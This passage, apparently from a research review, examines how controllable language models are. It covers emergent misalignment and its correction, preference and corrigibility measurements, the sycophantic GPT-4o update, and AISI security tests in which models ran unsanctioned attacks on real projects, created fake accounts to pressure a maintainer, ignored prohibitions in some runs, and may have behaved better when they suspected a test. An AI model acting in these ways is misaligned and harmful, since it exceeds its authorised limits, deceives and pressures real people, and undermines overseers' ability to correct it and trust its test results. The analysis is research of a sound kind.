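Wang and colleagues found that emergent misalignment was easy to undo. They took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, left 0.5 per cent misaligned. Good behaviour therefore also spreads beyond its training examples, as one would expect if both kinds of training act on the same character directions.

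The correction was less complete on other measures. In a broader test, some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their original levels after 180 steps. The model corrected with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. Training on an unrelated subject seems to reduce the broad misbehaviour more than it reduces the narrow habit that caused it.

Surface features of the data can also make a correction look more effective than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to correct the model and make it resistant to further risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they made the lengths similar, the resistance disappeared. They conclude that the length difference also explained much of the rapid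 recovery, though they tested only one model.

Dubiński and colleagues report a more serious problem. They fine-tuned misaligned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models could then pass the standard questions, but even after 10,000 examples they could give misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues related to code, such as an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which resembles the original training data.

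Mixing good examples into the training data had a similar result. With 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When told to answer in the Python format, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2 per cent. Some misalignment remained even with 5 per cent insecure code. Wang and colleagues had seen the toxic persona latent's activation rise at the same proportion, although their own test showed no misalignment. The latent may have reflected a real change that the test questions did not detect.

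Editing a model's weights after training has not worked better. Nadaf tried three ways of removing the persona directions from the weights, and none removed the misalignment. In one case, about 97 per cent of the direction re-formed inside the part of the model Nadaf had cleared. All three edits used the same method to translate activation directions into weights, so a better method might succeed. Removing the directions from the activations while the model ran reduced misaligned answers by about 36 per cent, which suggests a trained model can also produce such answers without those directions.

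Stopping the training early may be an easier way to prevent the spill-over. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned 93 per cent of the insecure-code task on average before their misalignment became statistically detectable. But Betley and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B kept improving at the task after its misalignment had begun to grow, so stopping early would lose some of that skill. The two results are compatible if the last few per cent of skill matter little. However, Schreiber and Goldstein may have missed some earlier misalignment, because their main experiments tested for it without the kind of cues that Dubiński and colleagues used, and because a small change could escape a significance test.

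Early stopping was much less effective for medical advice. Misalignment appeared after about 39 per cent of the training, and no model could learn 90 per cent of the task without becoming misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) similarly found that in most cases misalignment rose steadily as a model's training error fell, including in a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. Reckless medical advice is already close to the harm the tests measure, so there may be little narrow skill to learn separately.

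These models show little resistance to training, since a few dozen steps can change their answers to a wide range of questions. It is harder to limit a change to the intended behaviour, or to confirm that a correction holds in every context. A developer who has corrected a model should therefore test it on prompts that resemble the original bad data, as well as on general questions.

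## Comparisons of released models and reports from their use

Most of the experiments described so far change something inside a model or in its training. Studies of released models instead compare finished products, and incident reports describe what those products did in use. Both are good evidence of how far people can control current models, but they do little to explain why, because the models differ in much more than internal structure.

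### What prompts can reach

Nobody can try every starting point and every prompt to see whether a model is controllable, so Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, a toolkit released by Apple, estimate the controllable outputs by sampling. The researcher picks a property that software can measure, such as the length of a sentence, and divides its range into N possible values. The procedure then has four steps:

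1. Draw an opening for the conversation at random.
2. Run m conversations from that opening, each with a randomly drawn request, and record the final outputs. These are the estimated reachable outputs for that opening.
3. Repeat this for k openings.
4. Keep only the outputs that appeared for every opening.

In the paper's example, the four openings are "Hi", "Hello", "Hey" and an empty one, and the requests ask for a sentence of length 1 to 10. Suppose the model can produce lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 from three openings each, and the other lengths from fewer. If a length must be reachable from all four openings, no length is controllable. If the researcher tolerates failure from a quarter of the openings, lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are controllable, which is 40 per cent of the range.

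The method also comes with a statistical guarantee. If an output occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance of missing it in all m conversations is (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing any of N such outputs is at most N times that. To keep this below δ, the researcher needs

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

With ten lengths and both p and δ at 0.05, this gives 104 conversations per opening. A similar formula gives the number of openings, which is 57 when tolerating failure from 10 per cent of them with both error limits at 0.05. Neither calculation depends on how the model works inside.

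The guarantee provides much better evidence that a model can be controlled than that it cannot. Cheng and colleagues write that the estimate never leaves out an output that belongs in the controllable set, but their example contradicts this. If the researcher samples all four openings, no length appears for every one, so the estimate is empty. Similarly, an output that a model can reach from 95 per cent of openings meets the 90 per cent standard, but has only about a 5 per cent chance of appearing for all 57 sampled openings. Low coverage may therefore mean only that the model fails from a few unusual openings.

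In their main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked models for text of a given formality, from 0 to 1, and scored the result with a separate network. After each attempt, they told the model its score and the target. Without examples in the request, none of three models with 3 to 4 billion weights covered the whole range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered all of it, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models often overshot the target after feedback instead of settling on it.

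Coverage rose with size in Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, but accuracy remained poor. Even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. Cheng and colleagues compare this with 0.33, the expected error if the model chose its formality at random. The largest model did respond to requests, because the formality of its text correlated with what the user asked for, but its average error was no better than the 0.25 it would get by ignoring every request and always writing at a formality of 0.5.

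Coverage can be high when accuracy is low because any request that produces an output counts, as in Bhargava and colleagues' search for prompts. In the clearest case, two of the image generators tested in the paper could produce every level of colour saturation, but the level they produced had almost no relation to the level requested, with correlations below 0.1. A user could therefore hardly steer them, even though they were controllable in the formal sense.

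Size is also an unreliable guide to a model's performance on a particular task. When asked for sentences with a given average word length, Gemma3-4B covered 61 per cent of the range, SmolLM3-3B 18 per cent and Qwen3-4B only 7 per cent. Yet Qwen3-4B was the only one of the three to achieve full coverage when asked for an odd or even number. The models are nearly the same size, so something else must account for these differences. GenCtrl can't identify the cause because it uses only inputs and outputs.

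### Encouraging and forbidding instrumental behaviour

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* used prompts to try to steer behaviour that gives developers more reason to worry than formality does. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. Some researchers expect this to make more capable systems harder to control. The study tested that expectation by comparing Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion weights.

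The models responded to 76 written scenarios about matters such as shutdown, self-replication and monitoring. Each prompt ended in one of two short suffixes. One encouraged the model to finish its objective without interruption and to keep control of the resources it needed. The other required transparency and compliance with human overrides, and forbade deception, replication and resistance to shutdown. GPT-5.2 then judged whether each response proposed or endorsed instrumental behaviour:

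| Model | Encouraging suffix | Forbidding suffix | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.9% | 23.5% | 42.4 |
| 30B Base | 60.0% | 25.4% | 34.7 |
| 4B Instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% | 67.6 |
| 30B Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% | 78.9 |
| 4B Thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% | 71.8 |
| 30B Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% | 69.0 |

The gap, which measures how far prompts can steer a model, had no consistent relation to model size. It was wider in the larger Instruct model but narrower in the larger Base and Thinking models. Post-training made a much bigger difference. The tuned models had gaps of 68 to 79 points, compared with 35 and 42 for the base models.

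The study also reports that, under the forbidding suffix, the larger tuned models misbehaved less than the smaller ones. The difference is tiny for the Instruct models, where the percentages correspond to two answers out of 71 for the larger model and three for the smaller. The larger Instruct model also refused more often under that suffix, in 19.7 per cent of cases compared with 5.6 per cent for the smaller, so it avoided some instrumental behaviour by declining the task.

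These results count against the idea that more capable models generally stop responding to instructions, at least at these sizes. But the test was easy, because the forbidding suffix named much of the behaviour the judge was looking for, and each model wrote a single response instead of working through a long task. The test also had no condition without a suffix, so the gap doesn't show how far either suffix moved a model from its ordinary behaviour.

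Steerability also helps attackers, so the study distinguishes *authorised* steerability, which lets developers enforce the behaviour they intend, from *unauthorised* steerability, which lets others bring out behaviour the developers have forbidden. With these suffixes, the model that was easiest to restrain also had the widest range between good and bad behaviour.

### Preferences as a utility function

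A model that follows instructions might still have stable preferences of its own, and these could make it harder to correct. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact, and repeatedly asked each model which of two events it would prefer.

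They then fitted a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes have higher ones. Because models don't always give the same answer, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The predicted chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts a difference in utility into a probability between 0 and 1. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The software adjusts the averages and variances until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The better the match, the more coherent the preferences.

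Larger models had more coherent preferences. They were firmer, they formed cycles less often, and a utility function predicted the models' choices more accurately. In a cycle, a model prefers, for example, a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of such triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent.

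Mazeika and colleagues could also partly recover the preferences from the models' activations. They trained *linear probes*, which are simple formulas, to predict the utility of each outcome from these activations. The probes were more accurate in larger models. This suggests that the rankings are a kind of emergent structure, but a probe can pick up information that a model doesn't use when it makes a choice.

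The result most relevant to control is the *corrigibility score*, which measures how a model rates future changes to its own preferences. Suppose a model gives one outcome a utility of 2 and another −1. The researchers describe a future in which the model prefers the second outcome to the first, and measure the utility it gives that future. The severity of this reversal is the difference between the two outcomes' utilities, here 3. The score is the correlation, across many reversals, between their severity and the utilities the model gives them. A low score means that the model tends to give lower utility to reversals of stronger preferences.

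Corrigibility scores fell as models grew, but some of the decline may come from the measurement. Inconsistent answers pull any correlation towards zero, so a small model could score near zero whatever its attitude to change, while a larger model's more consistent answers would reveal any negative correlation. The score also records what a model says about an imagined future, not how it responds to training. Mazeika and colleagues accept that it isn't evidence that current models actively resist changes to their values.

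Fine-tuning substantially changed the preferences of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the one model they tried to correct. They trained it to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a language model answered as people with profiles based on US census data. On test questions, Llama's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, which removed about two-thirds of the disagreement.

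This is good evidence that a model can have measurable preferences and still be fairly easy to change. It doesn't settle the question for larger models, where the preferences were more coherent and the corrigibility scores lower. A better test would be to fine-tune models of several sizes on the same assembly data and compare how many examples each needs to change its preferences. If coherent preferences cause resistance, models with more coherent preferences should need more examples even when their general ability is similar. Training all the models on unrelated data afterward would show which ones revert to their old preferences.

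### How much depends on the question

One criticism of this method is that a model's answers may depend on the wording and format of the question. For example, some models tend to choose option A regardless of its content. Mazeika and colleagues therefore presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always chooses A then chooses each outcome half the time, so the method treats it as indifferent. They also used several wordings and found that larger models answered more consistently across them.

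That reply convincingly addresses the order of the options, but it suggests another explanation for the main trend. A small model that often chooses option A, whatever it says, will appear to have weak preferences. If larger models handle the format better, they will appear to have stronger preferences, even if size has little effect on the preferences themselves.

Forcing a choice between two options may matter more than the wording, because the model can't answer that it values them equally. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States. They also note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly. They take this to mean that large-scale analysis reveals values that direct questions miss. GPT-4o may instead have no fixed view, with each format producing its own answer.

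The way they calculate exchange rates can also make a weak tendency look extreme. They fit the utility of N lives to a curve of the form a × ln(N) + b, with separate values of a and b for each country. As an invented example, suppose that a is 0.2 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 0.46 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same utility as ten American lives, because 0.2 × ln(10) is about 0.46. Yet if the variances add up to 1, the model would choose to save one Japanese life over one American life only about 68 per cent of the time.

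Free-form questions help check whether the measured preferences hold when a model isn't limited to A or B. Mazeika and colleagues asked models questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 8B did so 36.6 per cent of the time, and 30.0 per cent after the fine-tuning. The measured preferences therefore carry over to free-form answers to some extent, especially in larger models, but models often name a different option.

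### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Laboratory tests can also miss failures that become obvious in use, as happened with the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI reported that the update had done well in its standard evaluations and in trials with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update.

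The failure was therefore mostly one of noticing the problem. Once OpenAI had done so, the new system prompt worked quickly, so the model was not especially resistant to prompting. Returning to the previous version also restored control, but this does not show whether further training could have corrected the updated model, because restoring old weights works equally well however the new ones are organised.

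### Unsanctioned attacks during a security test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found a more serious failure in July 2026 while testing models on a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The models also had access to the real internet, and AISI had disabled some of their safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August.

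Most of these runs involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine of them among that model's 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and AISI admitting that its test design had partly enabled it.

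During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so it might have attacked because it lacked information showing that the maintainer was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation at AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation. In long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary that the model continues from. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it directly about the attack.

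The added information changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions. After about four additions, it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. When it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions.

An explicit prohibition had much more effect. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. AISI reasonably considers this worrying, since a model should obey such an instruction every time. But a drop from all samples to 12 per cent is a large steering effect, although with only 25 samples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. The researchers placed the prohibition in the summary, next to notes in favour of attacking, and acknowledge that such limits would often appear in the system prompt or the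 user's instructions.

Other models also showed the gap between answers and actions seen in Mythos 5. All seven models in this part of the study except Claude Opus 5.5 often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. But the gap depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

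Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its reasoning favoured conclusions that would let it finish the task. It often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, but the researchers found no clearly bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was real. Less capable Claude models gave fewer bad reasons, so a lack of ability doesn't explain Mythos 5's errors. Models also frequently continued the attack without considering harm. Explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs, depending on the model.

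### Newer models and awareness of tests

To find out how widespread this behaviour is, AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. The table gives the share of runs in which a model reached the last stage, an attempt to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise:

| Model | Developer | Runs reaching the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
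| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The newer Claude models look much safer than Mythos 5, but they also more often raised the possibility that they were in a test of alignment. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of its runs. A model that behaves well because it detects a test might behave worse elsewhere, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the change.

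OpenAI's models changed in the opposite direction. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found more unsanctioned activity in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Awareness of the simulation complicates this comparison too. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might behave differently if it believed its actions had real effects, but the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

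The two developers' trends make it hard to argue that newer models are generally easier or harder to control. Capability probably does matter, though, because when Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, their reasoning mostly referred to practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. A more capable model would overcome more of these obstacles, so its attack rate could rise even if its willingness to attack stayed the same.

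The starting point also seems to matter a lot, and a model that avoids bad behaviour from a fresh start may still continue it when it is already under way. GPT-5.5 never reached the last stage in the 100 new exercises, and Mythos 5.1 almost never did, but both often continued the attack when they started from Mythos 5's edited summary. The models may have met fewer obstacles there, because the summary described a plan already in progress and a simulator supplied the responses to each step.

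### Why these cases can't identify the cause

Mythos 5's internal structure might explain why its actions differed from what it said. Under Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis of fractured representations, the model could have one mechanism for judging harm when someone asks about it and another for choosing actions during a long task, so that correcting one doesn't correct the other. But the model could also have a single, accurate representation of the maintainer as a real person, which has little influence because training has made finishing the task more important. Or the text of the summary could make continuing the plan much more likely.

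All three accounts predict the same answers and actions. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* argues more generally that incompatible accounts of a model's inner workings can fit the same outputs. Järviniemi and colleagues favour an explanation based on training, suggesting that training rewarded finishing tasks and that Mythos 5's alignment training carried over less well to long tasks than to direct questions. They describe their evidence as indirect because they lacked information about how Anthropic trained the model. They also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect the computation that produced the behaviour.

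Someone with access to Mythos 5's weights could test some of these explanations by looking for a direction in the activations that represents the target as a real person, then comparing its strength when the model answers questions and when it continues the attack. If the direction were active only during questions, that would support separate mechanisms. If it were active in both cases, they could strengthen it during the task and see whether the attacks stopped. Even a clear result would explain only this failure in this model, so it would not replace a comparison between models that differ only in structure.
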